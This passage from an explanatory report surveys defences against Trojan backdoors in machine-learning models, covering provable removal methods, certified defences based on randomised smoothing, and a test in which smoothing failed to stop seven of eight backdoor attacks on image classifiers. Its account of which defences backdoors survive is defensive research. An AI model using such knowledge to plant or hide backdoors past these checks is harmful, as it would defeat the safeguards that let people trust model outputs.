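Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for two kinds of method, neither of which needs access to the weights. The first works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and it protects each input of interest with high probability, much as in the example. The second removes all Trojans from the model, but it takes more computation and requires the correct answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few strong wave-like components describe well.

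No one knows a simple formula of this kind for reading road signs or answering questions in ordinary language. Adding the pixels of two road-sign photographs, for example, doesn't produce a photograph whose correct label can be worked out from the labels of the first two. The result shows that removing a Trojan doesn't always require detecting it, but it doesn't provide a way to repair the models in the rest of this report. The method that needs less computation also works as a guard, since it corrects individual answers but leaves the Trojan in the weights.

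### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit. The methods Reese and colleagues describe use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise during training so that small changes are less likely to affect the result. For a given input, the certificate guarantees that an attacker could not alter the prediction with any change below a certain size. Some versions also cover changes to the training data.

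The guarantee has limited value to someone who has downloaded a finished model, because protection against poisoned training data requires control over the training. The guarantee also covers only changes up to a certain size, which a bright sticker can exceed even though it alters only a few pixels.

Pang and colleagues tested smoothing, which averages a trained model's predictions over noisy copies of each input, against eight attacks. It reduced the success rate of seven of them by no more than half a percentage point. The eighth works only if its trigger is reproduced almost exactly, so a little noise was enough to stop it.

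The other attacks survived because a certificate of stability doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the model still classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign after noise is added, the averaged answer is also "speed limit". The certificate then guarantees only that very similar images will get the same wrong answer.
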